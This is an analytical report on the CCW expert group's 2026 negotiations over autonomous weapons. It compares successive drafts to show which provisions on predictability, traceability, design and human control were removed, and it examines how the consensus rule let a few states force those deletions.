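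In den Bosch closed Thursday evening's session by advising anyone with plans for Friday night to reconsider them. The next public statements came on Friday afternoon, when Türkiye said it was ready to join the consensus "based on the paragraphs we agreed on so far", according to the United Nations transcript. Delegations had therefore settled at least part of the text off camera since Thursday evening. Türkiye had meant to deliver its statement when the group adopted the report, but said that this would not be possible.

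### How many states supported the draft

The Post reported that the two governments secured the removal of provisions that most states supported. Three figures seem to support this, but they do not measure the same thing.

According to Thursday's transcripts, 34 of the 38 states that gave a first impression accepted the draft or viewed it favourably. Those 34 are only about a quarter of the convention's 128 parties. Most parties did not speak in that round. Some of them may have agreed with the Chair, and some may not have attended. The 34 had received the text only a few hours earlier, and several said that they had not yet studied it fully.

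The second is the majority of "countries at the meeting" that Le Poidevin reported on Friday. She gave no number and did not specify the version, though her sources most likely meant the draft of 3 September. The transcripts support her report if "at the meeting" means the states that joined the debate. Automated Decision Research counted 53 states that had spoken in their own name in the week's formal sessions by Friday morning, and 34 is a majority of those too.

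The third figure is 76, the number of states that supported starting negotiations based on the group's text. Seventy of them are parties to the convention, which makes this the only one of the three figures that amounts to a majority of the parties. Automated Decision Research compiled the count over a year. By the end of 2025, 46 states supported starting negotiations on this basis. Another 26 joined in March 2026, when the African Group made a statement, and four more signed up to Brazil's statement at the last session. Many of the 76 are on the list because a group spoke for them.

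But these states endorsed versions of the text from May 2025 to 31 August 2026, all older than the draft that delegations discussed on Thursday. They supported moving to negotiations, which a government can do while disliking some of the text's paragraphs. Pakistan, for example, joined Brazil's statement but said on Thursday that paragraph 35 needed work. The count is also not independent of the campaign for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots lists the Automated Decision Research website next to its own, and Human Rights Watch cites Stop Killer Robots for the figure of 70 parties.

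Support for a particular provision is harder to measure than support for the whole draft. On Wednesday afternoon and Thursday, at least thirteen parties spoke in favour of keeping some version of the sub-paragraph on predictability, several of them with a qualifier such as "adequately". Two wanted to delete it. On Thursday the Chair cut off the discussion with six delegations, including Brazil and China, still waiting to speak. Supporters of paragraph 47 outnumbered opponents four to one, with South Korea wanting a substitute.

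The Post's phrase is therefore fair if it means most of the governments that spoke. It would be wrong to read it as a majority of the convention's 128 parties, since nobody polled them on any single provision. There is better evidence that few states objected, since on each provision that delegations discussed in public on Thursday, no more than a handful asked for a deletion or weaker wording. They were not always the same states.

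## What the successive drafts show was removed and kept

When the public reading ended on Thursday, thirteen paragraphs were still in dispute, and the package on human control had been left for that evening's informal meeting. Comparing the drafts shows what happened to those passages. UNODA's meeting page lists five texts: the rolling texts of 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, the July draft, the 3 September draft and the final report. The June and July texts are the same in substance, so they count as one version. By the Wednesday of the last week, delegations were discussing that version with the Chair's August suggestions added.

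The December wording comes from the GGE on LAWS rolling text, but the later wording is partly a reconstruction. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the main paragraphs of the July draft, and delegates read out parts of the 3 September draft in session. The best evidence of the final report's wording is how the Chair and governments described it at a preparatory meeting the following week. Their remarks are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a machine-made transcript.

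Drafts show what changed and when, but not who asked for the change. A phrase may have disappeared because one delegation refused it or because the group traded it for something else, and the drafts would look the same either way.

| Provision | Earlier wording | Final report | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability, reliability, traceability | July: targeting functions "adequately predictable and reliable"; 3 September: "adequately reliable", "predictable", "traceable" | No reference | After the 3 September draft |
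| Explainability | July: required alongside the other three | No reference | In the 3 September draft |
| Ethical considerations | December: "due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference | Probably after the 3 September draft |
| Design and development | December: all provisions "must be taken into account in the design, development, and use" of the weapons | Provision gone | After the 3 September draft, probably by Friday afternoon |
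| Scope of the law | December: "international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law) | "International law applicable in armed conflict" | At least partly by the 3 September draft |
| Human review of targets | December: "assessment of legal obligations by a human", especially of the effects of target selection | Gone, if this is the provision the Post meant | Probably after the 3 September draft |
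| Weapons with unforeseeable effects | December: no use if effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" | Prohibition gone | After the 3 September draft, probably by Friday afternoon |
| Changes to a mission | December: no significant change by the system "without human intervention" | Measure gone | Probably on Friday evening |
| Modified weapons | December: new review after changes with a "significant impact" on targeting or effects | Provision gone | After the 3 September draft |
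| Manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling, transfer | December: states "shall refrain" if a weapon cannot comply with the law | Provision gone | In the 3 September draft |
| Restriction to military objects | December: "restrict their use to military objects" | Restriction gone | By the July draft |

### Which cuts belong to the last day

Seven of these eleven provisions were, or very probably were, in the 3 September draft but are missing from the final report. Delegations must have cut them between Thursday morning and Friday night. This includes Thursday evening's informal meeting, so they may have cut some before the fifteen hours the Post described.

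The paragraph numbering shows that the text lost at least two paragraphs between Thursday and Friday afternoon, one before the measures for human control and another after legal reviews. On Thursday, the measures were in paragraph 37, legal reviews in 38 and the last of the elements in 47. In the statement that Türkiye read out on Friday afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, the measures were in paragraph 36, legal reviews in 37 and the recommendations, which follow the elements, in 46.

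Deleting paragraph 32, on weapons with unforeseeable effects, and paragraph 47, on design and development, would produce these paragraph numbers. Both provisions are missing from the final report, so they are the most likely deletions. This is only an inference, because merging other paragraphs would have shifted the numbers in the same way.

Türkiye's statement also suggests that the verb in the main prohibition, in paragraph 31, had changed. On Friday afternoon Türkiye listed it among the formulations that use "must". The group had probably accepted Russia's "must not be used", or similar wording, in place of "prohibited" before the evening session began.

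Only one deletion seems to have been made on Friday evening. That afternoon, Türkiye was still explaining how it understood paragraph 36(d), which covered mission parameters (the limits within which a weapon carries out its task). The following week, Norway and France said that the final report lacked limits on changing those parameters, according to the United Nations transcript. Unless Türkiye was working from an outdated version, the group dropped the measure in the last hours before adoption.

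### What the deleted provisions would have required

The December text does not contain the terms predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. According to Acheson, some observers complained in January that previously agreed language on three of them was missing. Those three were back by June, and the ICRC found all four in paragraph 39(c) of the July draft. Brazil told the preparatory meeting that all previous versions of the rolling text had referred to reliability, predictability and traceability, but the December version referred to none of them.

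The July draft applied the qualifier "adequately" to both predictability and reliability. The August suggestions omitted it, and on Wednesday Australia and Singapore asked for it or a similar word, according to the United Nations transcript. The 3 September draft restored it for reliability only.

In practice, the provision would have required an army to test a weapon until it could show how often the weapon failed and how it behaved under the expected conditions. Australia said a system needs to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. Ukraine thought any responsible commander would want reliability and predictability anyway, and called the provision "ordinary common sense".

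Traceability would probably have been the hardest requirement to meet, because the army would have had to keep records of what each weapon did. A drone that destroys itself on impact would have to transmit those records before it hits, which is difficult when the enemy is jamming its radio link.

Even the 3 September draft only recommended these measures, because paragraph 39 used "should". The December text said that states should take the corresponding measures "in addition to their legal obligations". In *Box IV* (2026), a statement from the March session, Stop Killer Robots asked the group to delete those words because the campaign wanted a legally binding instrument.

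**Ethical considerations.** The December text included a measure requiring a responsible chain of command, a human assessment of legal obligations, and due regard for ethical considerations. Ireland later confirmed that the 5 June text still recognised the role of ethical perspectives.

On Thursday the Chair split one of the control measures so that its opening would stand alone, and moved the rest to a new sub-paragraph, according to the United Nations transcript. This was probably the measure on the chain of command, because the one on mission parameters, third in December, was now fourth. If so, the ethical clause was still in the text on Thursday morning.

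It is hard to say what the clause would have changed. A commander might have had to ask whether a machine should carry out a lawful attack, such as one on fleeing soldiers. But the December text set no standard for the answer and did not require anyone to record it.

Some ethical language probably survived elsewhere. The December text also repeated the CCW's statement that civilians and combatants remain under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Judging by its position, this statement became paragraph 30, which passed without objection on Thursday.

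The December provision required states to consider every prohibition and measure when designing and developing a weapon, as well as when using it. Engineers would have had to ask at the outset how an operator could limit the search area or call off an attack. The 3 September draft narrowed the duty to specified paragraphs, which Brazil welcomed because it made the duty more concrete.

Human Rights Watch reports that the final version of the report removes references to design and development. The final version still covers some steps before a weapon reaches the battlefield, since it includes legal reviews and, in the Chair's description, measures for various stages of the life cycle. But a legal review late in development may find a problem when it is already expensive to fix.

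**International law.** Human Rights Watch seems to overstate this change when it describes it as a narrowing from all international law to humanitarian law alone. In presenting the final report, the Chair spoke of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", and Brazil used the same phrase. That phrase is narrower than December's "international law, in particular IHL" but wider than humanitarian law. For instance, the International Court of Justice considers that human rights law continues to apply in wartime.

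The change also began before Friday. In December, paragraph 45, on preventing violations, referred to "international law, including IHL". According to the United Nations transcript, the paragraph already had the narrower phrase when the Chair read it out on Thursday afternoon. It is less clear when the paragraphs on human control changed.

The difference matters most outside war. The ICRC warns that police or other security forces could acquire autonomous weapons designed for use against people. Human rights law allows these agencies to use force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary, and the ICRC thinks the weapons would probably violate that rule. A text confined to armed conflict does not cover their use in policing and security work.

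IANS's summary of the Post's report suggests that a person would have had to review each target. The December text has no such requirement, and nobody publicly quoted one from the later drafts, although two measures come close.

The more likely candidate is the human assessment of legal obligations, which in December applied "in particular" to the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions. Before launch, a commander or legal adviser would have had to check whether a weapon programmed to attack certain vehicles could do so lawfully in that place. The check would have covered the kind of target and the likely effects, without requiring anyone to confirm each vehicle.

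The other candidate is the measure on mission parameters. As Norway described it, the measure would have required a human to authorise material changes to "mission and target parameters". This would have stopped a weapon from adding a new type of target on its own, but would not have required a person to approve targets that fit the original instructions.

Panama regretted that the final report lacked some guidance on applying human judgement and control in practice, which is consistent with the removal of either measure. No government at the preparatory meeting said that a review of individual targets had been removed.

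### What the two lists of deletions leave out

Human Rights Watch's list is longer than the Post's because it also includes explainability, traceability, design and development, and the narrower reference to international law. Only the Post mentions human review of targets.

The lists also cover different periods. The Post attributed the deletions it listed to the last day, whereas Human Rights Watch compared the final report with the progress the group had made over its mandate. Explainability was already gone by Thursday morning, so it belongs on a list like Human Rights Watch's but not on the Post's.

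Neither list includes the prohibition in paragraph 32, the review of modified weapons or the limits on changing a mission. These were arguably more serious losses than the missing adjectives, because paragraph 32 was an outright prohibition and the review came under "must" in the 3 September draft, while predictability and reliability were in a paragraph that said "should".

Several speakers at the preparatory meeting mentioned these removals. Brazil and the ICRC regretted the missing prohibition, which the ICRC said had enjoyed broad support throughout the mandate. Ireland and France mentioned the review of modified weapons, and the United States listed it as one of the subjects the group had run out of time for.

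The lists also omit cuts made before the last week. In August, the ICRC objected that the July draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to change its status that way.

The paragraph on manufacture and stockpiling had also changed before the Chair removed it. The December version let states keep small numbers of banned weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, provided they destroyed them afterwards. Acheson reports that some observers called this a loophole. The exceptions were apparently gone by the last week, when Australia wanted a future instrument to include them.

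### What survived

The definition in paragraph 25 was kept, but its wording changed. In the December version, a weapon remained covered if a human operator had set the parameters of its targets. The apparent exception for a "specific group of targets" came later.

The drafts also kept the prohibition of weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, but governments disagree about how clear it is. At the preparatory meeting, France found clear prohibitions in the report, and Spain said the report followed the two-tier approach. Brazil thought the clear language on prohibitions had weakened, and Cuba regretted the loss of prohibitions on use. The switch from "prohibited" to "must not" and the deletion of paragraph 32 would together explain this disagreement.

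The wording on legal reviews became stronger after December, when they were among the things that states "should" do. On Friday afternoon they were still under "must", although each state has to conduct them only in accordance with its own obligations. The change may therefore add no new duty for a state that no treaty requires to review its weapons.

The final report still treats control and human judgement as necessary for compliance with the law, but the wording has changed. The December text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while the final report refers to "control and human judgment". On Thursday, the University of Nottingham had been worried about the missing "human" before "control". According to France, the report reaffirms that humans exercise the control, which should ease that concern. According to Italy, they may do so "directly or indirectly". Indirect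 control could mean that a commander sets limits at launch and does not supervise the weapon in flight.

It is less certain which practical measures survived. The Chair mentioned "relevant measures" for exercising control, and Brazil referred to a baseline. Norway said the report contained only some of the measures needed. The ICRC regretted that the report mostly restated general rules instead of giving specific guidance to those who develop and use the weapons. In August, it had described paragraph 36(a)–(d) of the July draft as practical operational guidance and warned against losing that level of detail.

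The measures to reduce risk include steps to counter bias, and the Chair called their range broad. France said the group still had to discuss the technical characteristics of testing and evaluation, and Mexico would have liked firmer provisions on testing and bias. Testing therefore probably remains in the report, but with less detail about how to do it.

The report affirms that states and people cannot transfer accountability to a machine. The duty to deal with incidents had become less specific before the last day. The December draft required states to have effective internal mechanisms for "investigation, reporting and appropriate action" after a possible violation. The 3 September draft omitted those words, and Britain pointed out that the sentence no longer had an object. France later said the group still had to work on how to implement accountability in practice.

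### One weapon under both texts

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose an army buys one that can recognise armoured vehicles. A brigade sends it over a ten-kilometre strip of farmland with a village at one end for forty minutes, and nobody confirms the target before it dives.

Both texts cover this weapon, because it chooses its own targets from a class. Under both, the army should also conduct a legal review before fielding it, to the extent that the state's own obligations require. The 3 September draft, unlike the final report, would also have required the army to consider the specified paragraphs during design. The army might then, for example, have required a way to confine the search to a fixed area.

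A year later, a software update enables the munition to recognise military trucks as well. The 3 September draft would have required a new review, because the update materially affects which targets the weapon selects. The final report does not mention reviews after modification. The army might still review the update if its government considers the altered munition a new weapon under Article 36, but governments can disagree about when a change is large enough to make a weapon new.

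Before launch, the commander still has to apply distinction, proportionality and precautions under both texts. Paragraph 32 of the 3 September draft would have added a clear test by prohibiting use of the munition near the village if the commander could not anticipate and limit what it might do there. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so removing the paragraph does not make such a launch lawful, but the commander's lawyers have to derive the answer from the general rules.

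The brigade might also have to limit the types of target, the flight time and the search area. The December text included such limits, and the Chair said on Thursday that part of paragraph 37 followed the group's 2023 report. Nobody at the preparatory meeting said outright that these limits had been removed. But Maat for Peace, an observer organisation, called for precise limits on time, area and target type, which may mean it found them missing or too weak.

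Suppose the munition finds no armoured vehicles and starts to search the road through the village, outside its original area. The 3 September draft required a human decision for a material change of this kind, but the final report leaves that requirement out. The commander remains responsible for the result, but no provision specifically requires the army to prevent the munition from changing its own mission.

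Finally, the munition hits a civilian bus. Under both texts, a human remains accountable and humanitarian law applies to the attack. Under the 3 September draft, the army should also have been able to trace what the munition detected and how it classified the bus. Without those records, investigators may know who launched the munition but not whether the cause was a reckless order, a software fault or an unforeseeable error.

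### How much "can be understood" replaces

The Chair told the preparatory meeting that the measures to reduce risk depend on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". The December wording was "are understood". He changed the verb in the 3 September draft because, he said, an understanding is difficult to ensure. It is unclear whether the remaining phrase has some of the same effect as the deleted terms.

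The requirement to understand a weapon's anticipated effects probably replaces much of the predictability requirement. An army cannot understand a munition's anticipated effects over a village if it cannot say what the munition will do there. Meeting the requirement would take tests in conditions like those of the planned attack, as predictability would have. But an army that understands that a weapon behaves erratically in snow could meet the requirement and still use the weapon there, which paragraph 32 would have prohibited. In August the ICRC had treated that prohibition and paragraph 39(c) as working together, and the final report has neither.

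If tests show that the munition mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle in one attack out of twenty, its effects are easy to understand, but few armies would call it reliable. The surviving requirement obliges a state to find out the error rate but does not limit it. The law still requires a commander who knows the rate to consider it when judging whether an attack is proportionate.

The phrase only partly covers explainability. Engineers can test a system thousands of times and learn what it does without learning why. The test results may be enough to understand its effects on familiar terrain, but they are a weaker guide to new terrain, where the system may react to features nobody knew it was using.

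The wording also doesn't specify who must understand the weapon. A munition might meet the "can be understood" requirement if the manufacturer's engineers could explain it, even if the officer who launches it could not. Training for operators would close that gap, and the December text included it. Nothing in the Chair's summary on Thursday indicated that he had removed it. His account of the final report mentions use and anticipated effects but not the "capabilities and limitations" of the December text, though he may have just shortened the sentence.

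Nothing in the phrase replaces traceability. An army seeks to understand a weapon's anticipated effects before an attack, whereas traceability concerns what investigators can reconstruct afterwards. A government that wants its munitions to keep or transmit records for such investigations will have to require them in its own procurement rules.

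## How the consensus rule turns an objection into a deletion

Several provisions removed after Thursday had more defenders than opponents in the public session. The defenders lost because the group could adopt its report only if no party objected, and the parties that wanted less in the text could more easily do without a report.

### Whether the parties could have voted

The expert group could not vote on 4 September because its mandate required it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus" (reprinted in United Nations, 2025). The parties had agreed on this mandate in 2023, in talks closed to civil society, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that monitors the CCW.

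The consensus rule is less clear for the Review Conference, to which the group reported. The word "consensus" does not appear in the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980). Under Article 8, states adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which the parties have treated as a consensus rule because states adopted the convention without a vote. Rule 34 of the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) refers back to the same article and adds nothing about majorities. Tim Caughley, a fellow at the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in a guest post for Disarmament Insight (2011) that the 2011 conference used the same rules.

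Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, argues that consensus is only a tradition. The delegates of 1980 took no votes because they could not agree on how to vote. She cites a 1995 opinion in which the UN's legal office said that this failure to agree set no rule for the future and that the conference is free to choose another procedure. According to Caughley, opponents of a strict consensus rule went along in 1980 only because the treaty's terms were hardly in dispute, and they reserved their position on later decisions.

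Changing the tradition would still be difficult, because the conference would have to decide on that too. Rosert relies on Rule 18, under which a majority of the participating parties forms a quorum. But a quorum only sets how many parties must be present, not how many must agree. A President could perhaps rule that a majority is enough. Under Rule 20, that ruling would stand unless the conference overruled it, so the objectors would be the ones who needed a decision. The objectors, who include the states with the most advanced weapons, might also walk out.

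Article 8 gives a majority one firm power. No single party can prevent a negotiating conference that 65 others support. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots recommended this route if the Review Conference could not agree on a negotiating mandate. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol "in the same manner" as the convention, so an objector could object again when the conference came to adopt the protocol. States that are not parties to the convention would also take part fully. They include Iran and North Korea, two of the three states that blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013.

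Under each possible rule, the 70 parties that favoured negotiations would have fared differently:

| Rule | What it takes among 128 parties | Result with 70 in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of all parties | 65 | Passes with five to spare |
| Two-thirds of all parties | 86 | Falls 16 short |
| Two-thirds of those voting | Twice as many in favour as against | Passes if no more than 35 vote against |
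| Consensus | No objection | Fails if one party objects |

The margin of five is less secure than it looks. Article 8 counts the parties that agree, so a government that never answers the Secretary-General's letter has the same effect as one that refuses. Some of the 70 are on the list only because a regional group spoke for them, and they might not reply. Rosert would require two-thirds of all parties, so 70 would have been too few. Midway through the November conference, the campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. At least 86 of those states would have to be parties to meet her threshold.

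Consensus is hard to reach even when nobody intends to obstruct. If each of the 128 parties had a 99% chance of tolerating a given paragraph, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would tolerate it would be 0.99^128, or about 28%. This exaggerates the difficulty, because real governments follow their allies and trade concessions, but it shows why a long text rarely survives intact.

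### Who could leave without a report

A party's bargaining power in such talks depends largely on what it would have if the talks failed. The United States and Russia hold that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. That law would have stayed in force without a report. Brazil and Austria would have lost three years' work two months before the conference that was to decide what came next.

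Suppose a draft has ten provisions, and a supporter of a treaty values each at one point and having no report at zero. A party threatens to block the report unless the group deletes three provisions. The supporter agrees, because seven points are better than none. Another party then demands two more deletions, and the supporter agrees again, because five points are still better than none. Each objector can get provisions deleted without convincing anyone that they are bad, as long as the others believe the objector would really block the report.

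Supporters can also threaten to block the report unless the deleted provisions are restored. But blocking it would lose them all the provisions still in it, while the objector would lose little, so their threat is less believable. Switzerland and Brazil both warned against further cuts on Thursday, but neither blocked the report on Friday night.

Because no part of the text was agreed until all of it was, supporters could not secure the uncontested paragraphs before negotiating the rest, and an objection to one adverb could put the whole text at risk. The cuts were also mostly small. One of the Washington Post's sources, whom InternetUA quotes in Ukrainian, called the process death by a thousand paper cuts. No single edit seems worth the collapse of a three-year negotiation, so a government that wants to resist has no obvious point to do so. Belgium warned before the final session against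 deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF).

The deadline helped the objectors. In March, a delegation could respond to a proposed deletion by asking for more time or by bringing new wording to the next session. On 4 September, no sessions remained under the mandate, so postponing a dispute meant having no report. Stopping the clock gave the delegations more hours that night, but they still had to finish before they left.

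A state can object to part of a document without having it deleted. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, describe a growing practice of dissociation, in which a state lets a document pass but declares that it does not accept certain parts. In July 2025 the United States dissociated itself from four passages in the final report of a UN working group on cybersecurity because of references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals. In Geneva, a party could likewise have left "predictable" in the text and put its disagreement on record. But the word would then have remained available to anyone drafting a treaty, so a party that could have it removed had little reason to settle for recording its disagreement.

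### Why both sides wanted some report

For supporters of a treaty, the weakened report still had some value. Human Rights Watch called it "significantly watered down" but thought it still allowed for more concrete action in November. Without it, the Review Conference would have had only a Chair's draft that no party had formally accepted. Its wording could also serve as "agreed language" in later talks. Ebo and Prizeman note that diplomats are less likely to give that status to wording adopted by vote or with dissociations. A weak text that all parties had accepted might therefore be more useful later than a strong one that the United States and Russia had rejected. This advantage is uncertain, since some states go back on language they once accepted.

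The objectors also had reason to want a report, because a failure would have strengthened the argument for taking the subject to a forum without a veto. In November 2024, the United States, China, India, Israel and Türkiye were among 14 states that called the CCW the appropriate forum, or the most appropriate one, according to Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. The United Nations transcript shows that Türkiye repeated the point on the final afternoon and tied it to consensus. For these governments, a modest report helped keep the talks in a forum where they could control the outcome.

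Ebo and Prizeman observe that when one delegation breaks consensus, other states can "hide behind" it while it takes the blame for all of them. The political risk of blocking alone probably limited how far the United States and Russia could push their objections. On Thursday the United States asked to drop the word "must" from the paragraph on legal reviews, but the word was still there on Friday afternoon.

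Both sides could therefore accept a report that was weak enough for the objectors and still worth having for the supporters. A range of texts would probably have met both conditions, and the objectors' stronger position pushed the result towards the weaker end. The supporters might have kept more if they could have convinced the objectors that they preferred no report to a weak one.

### Why large delegations have an advantage

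All 128 parties have the same right to object, but some can use it more easily. Under consensus, silence counts as acceptance, so if the Chair moves on before a delegation has had time to work out what an edit means, that delegation has accepted it.

Even a diplomat who spots a harmful edit in time has to object in front of everyone to save the paragraph, and few would risk blocking the report without instructions from home. The American and Russian teams had more lawyers, and they knew which edits were coming because they had proposed them.

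Under Rule 30 of the 2006 rules, delegations should normally receive proposals in their working languages no later than the day before they discuss them. But the President may allow amendments that arrive the same day or that nobody has circulated. The expert group worked under the rules of the 2021 Review Conference, adapted to its own meetings. If those rules kept this provision, in den Bosch could have insisted on a day's notice, but doing so on the last night would have left him with no final text to adopt.

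### How earlier talks ended

The expert group had held similar late-night talks before. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, an undated report on an earlier session, describes delegations working until 3 a.m. on the last day. Russia and the United States objected to naming human control as a critical issue, and the group adopted what Reaching Critical Will calls a minimalistic document.

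In *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, Klare (2022) attributes the group's failure to submit a report in 2021 to Russia and other opponents of a ban. The Review Conference that December could agree only on another ten days of talks in 2022. Human Rights Watch (2021) reports that a few countries also blocked progress on incendiary weapons at the conference. The group's failure to submit a report in 2021 gave delegations in 2026 good reason to believe that Russia would rather have no report than one it disliked.

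The group did adopt reports in the next two years. In July 2022, a draft with majority support was "hollowed out" by the final Friday, in the words of Acheson (2022), in *Road to nowhere*. The 2023 session ended early on a Saturday, after the group had excluded observers at Russia's insistence. Its main conclusion was that states must not use autonomous weapons that are incapable of complying with humanitarian law. Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023) calls this circular, since the law already forbids such use. (The organisation takes its name from the treaty provision on legal reviews.)

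Most of these accounts come from groups that campaign for a treaty, and they cover who objected in more detail than what those governments offered in return. But they consistently describe a draft with broad support, late objections by a few states, and a thinner text on the last night. The same sequence recurred in November 2026, when the parties replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" in the early hours of a Saturday, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

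By contrast, the other states refused to give in at the annual meeting of the parties in November 2024. Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if non-governmental organisations were limited to attending official plenary meetings and speaking once each, informally, after states had finished the whole agenda. Varella reports that Austria, Germany, Japan, the United States and several others rejected this. The parties spent nearly all of the first day on the dispute and then held the rest of the meeting informally. The other states could refuse because they could still deliver their statements and discuss the Chair's work without formal rules. In September 2026 the group needed a formal decision to adopt its report, which an informal meeting could not have made.

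The 2024 dispute also shows that the United States and Russia do not always object together. It had a lasting effect, since few governments want to preside over such meetings. A year later, the Eastern European states gave up their right to nominate the President of the 2026 Review Conference, and according to Reaching Critical Will (2025), it seemed hard to find anyone willing to take the role.

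### Landmines and cluster munitions

States that could not get a ban through the CCW have twice negotiated one elsewhere. When the First Review Conference, held in 1995 and 1996, could not agree on comprehensive measures against anti-personnel mines, Canada invited interested governments to Ottawa. The draft rules for the final negotiations, held in Oslo in September 1997, allowed a two-thirds vote if states could not reach consensus, and the states adopted the Mine Ban Convention that year. After the CCW also failed to make progress on cluster munitions, which scatter smaller bombs over a wide area, a second group of governments concluded a treaty on them in 2008.

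By January 2021, according to Rosert, the mine treaty had 164 parties, the cluster munition treaty 110 and the CCW 125. The cluster munition treaty's parties try to reach general agreement, but under the United Nations rules for their meetings, two-thirds of those voting can decide a matter of substance. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither the mine treaty nor the cluster munition treaty.

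The CCW parties kept negotiating their own protocol on cluster munitions after 2008. The draft before the 2011 Review Conference largely confined the ban to munitions produced before 1980, as Caughley explained in his Disarmament Insight post. These were more than thirty years old and of doubtful military value. Some governments valued the draft because it might bring in major producers that would never sign the stricter 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. Most members of that convention opposed the protocol or were indifferent to it, and the CCW never adopted it.

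Supporters of strict rules were in a much stronger position in 2011 than in 2026. They already had their own treaty, so they lost nothing if the weaker protocol failed. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons had no such treaty.

### The case for consensus

The absence of the largest military powers from both treaties is also the best argument for consensus. Rules on autonomous weapons will have the greatest effect if they bind the armies that build and use them. A ban by a hundred states without such weapons would change little on the battlefield. France made a similar objection to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which states adopted by 122 votes to one without any nuclear power taking part. France predicted that the treaty would not lead to the dismantling of a single weapon.

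Rosert wants to abolish the consensus rule but concedes much of this. States are more likely to comply with rules they have agreed to, and a shared forum exposes opponents of new rules to arguments that may gradually change their positions. This effect would fade if supporters of arms control met only with each other.

Consensus also protects smaller states. A majority of governments may find it easy to prohibit a weapon they neither own nor need, even if a country with a hostile neighbour needs it. At the 2024 meeting, for example, Greece defended mines other than anti-personnel mines as necessary for its national defence. Under majority voting, states far from any front line could outvote Greece. A country short of soldiers might see autonomous weapons as similarly necessary.

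A single forum also spares allies conflicting obligations. The Netherlands took part in negotiating the nuclear ban but voted against it, partly because the treaty was incompatible with its NATO commitments. An autonomous weapons treaty without the United States could create similar problems for allies that share American targeting networks.

And consensus has produced a ban, the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which also forbids their transfer.

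### What the veto has produced

The blinding laser ban is weaker evidence than it seems, because no army yet depended on the weapon. Rosert points out that it is the only treaty banning a category of weapon that the CCW passed in the forty years after 1980. She considers the CCW's later protocol on unexploded ordnance fairly weak because it makes the contaminated countries, rather than the armies that left the explosives, responsible for clearance. These cases, together with the 2011 draft on old cluster munitions, support the complaint that a veto yields rules only for what the major powers already do or can easily stop doing.

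Another weakness in the argument that consensus secures the participation of powerful states is that states join each protocol separately. A government may therefore weaken the rules for everyone else and then not join. Consensus gives such a state a reason to negotiate, but it cannot guarantee that the state will be bound.

How much consent matters also depends on the kind of rule. Ebo and Prizeman suggest that more flexible procedures could work for some norms of humanitarian law, whereas rules on possessing nuclear weapons need the agreement of the states that have them. Most of the draft on autonomous weapons concerned how armies use them. A majority could plausibly set a standard for use that courts, allies and military lawyers might take up, even in states that voted against it. The deleted paragraph on manufacture and stockpiling was closer to the nuclear case, since it would have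 achieved little without the producers' agreement.

### Taking the subject to the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly can vote, and its disarmament committee routinely does. In the 2025 session, the committee voted on 49 of the 63 drafts it adopted. The CCW's preamble states that the Assembly may examine whether to broaden the convention's prohibitions.

The Assembly has previously adopted treaties that a consensus rule had blocked. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the Arms Trade Treaty at the last negotiating conference. Some delegations argued that the overwhelming support for the treaty amounted to consensus, but the conference's President ruled that it did not. Supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to three, with 23 abstentions. Australia had done the same in 1996 with the treaty banning nuclear tests, after insisting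 that the case was exceptional and set no precedent.

The Assembly could also start negotiations itself, as it did for the nuclear ban. Brazil, Chile and Mexico said at the end of the 2021 Review Conference that they would consider an alternative to the CCW. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries as supporters of a binding instrument. If all are UN members, they make up slightly more than two-thirds of the UN's 193 members. They could start from the fuller June draft instead of the report of 4 September.

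But a vote in the Assembly cannot make any state join a treaty, and its resolutions are generally only recommendations. The powers might also not attend talks held under one. Klare (2026) reports that the United States stayed away from a three-day exchange on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, which the UN's disarmament office had organised under an Assembly resolution.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2025) expected that states would have to decide at the end of 2026 whether to extend, adapt or replace the existing forums. A credible threat to leave the CCW affects the bargaining inside it, because objectors have more to lose if the other states might really leave. In September 2026 the threat was probably weak. France, South Korea and Australia, which were all active in drafting the text, were among the 14 states that had defended the CCW as the right forum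 in 2024. A treaty process without them would have had fewer militarily advanced members, and the United States and Russia had reason to doubt that the majority would leave together.

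## How governments explained and judged the result

Governments explained themselves in public within days of adopting the report, when the CCW parties met on Monday 7 September for a three-day Preparatory Committee to organise the November Review Conference. The final report was presented there on Tuesday by in den Bosch, and 26 parties and four observer organisations responded. None of the parties disowned the report. About a dozen said it fell short of their hopes, but nobody named the governments responsible.

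### The case for the report

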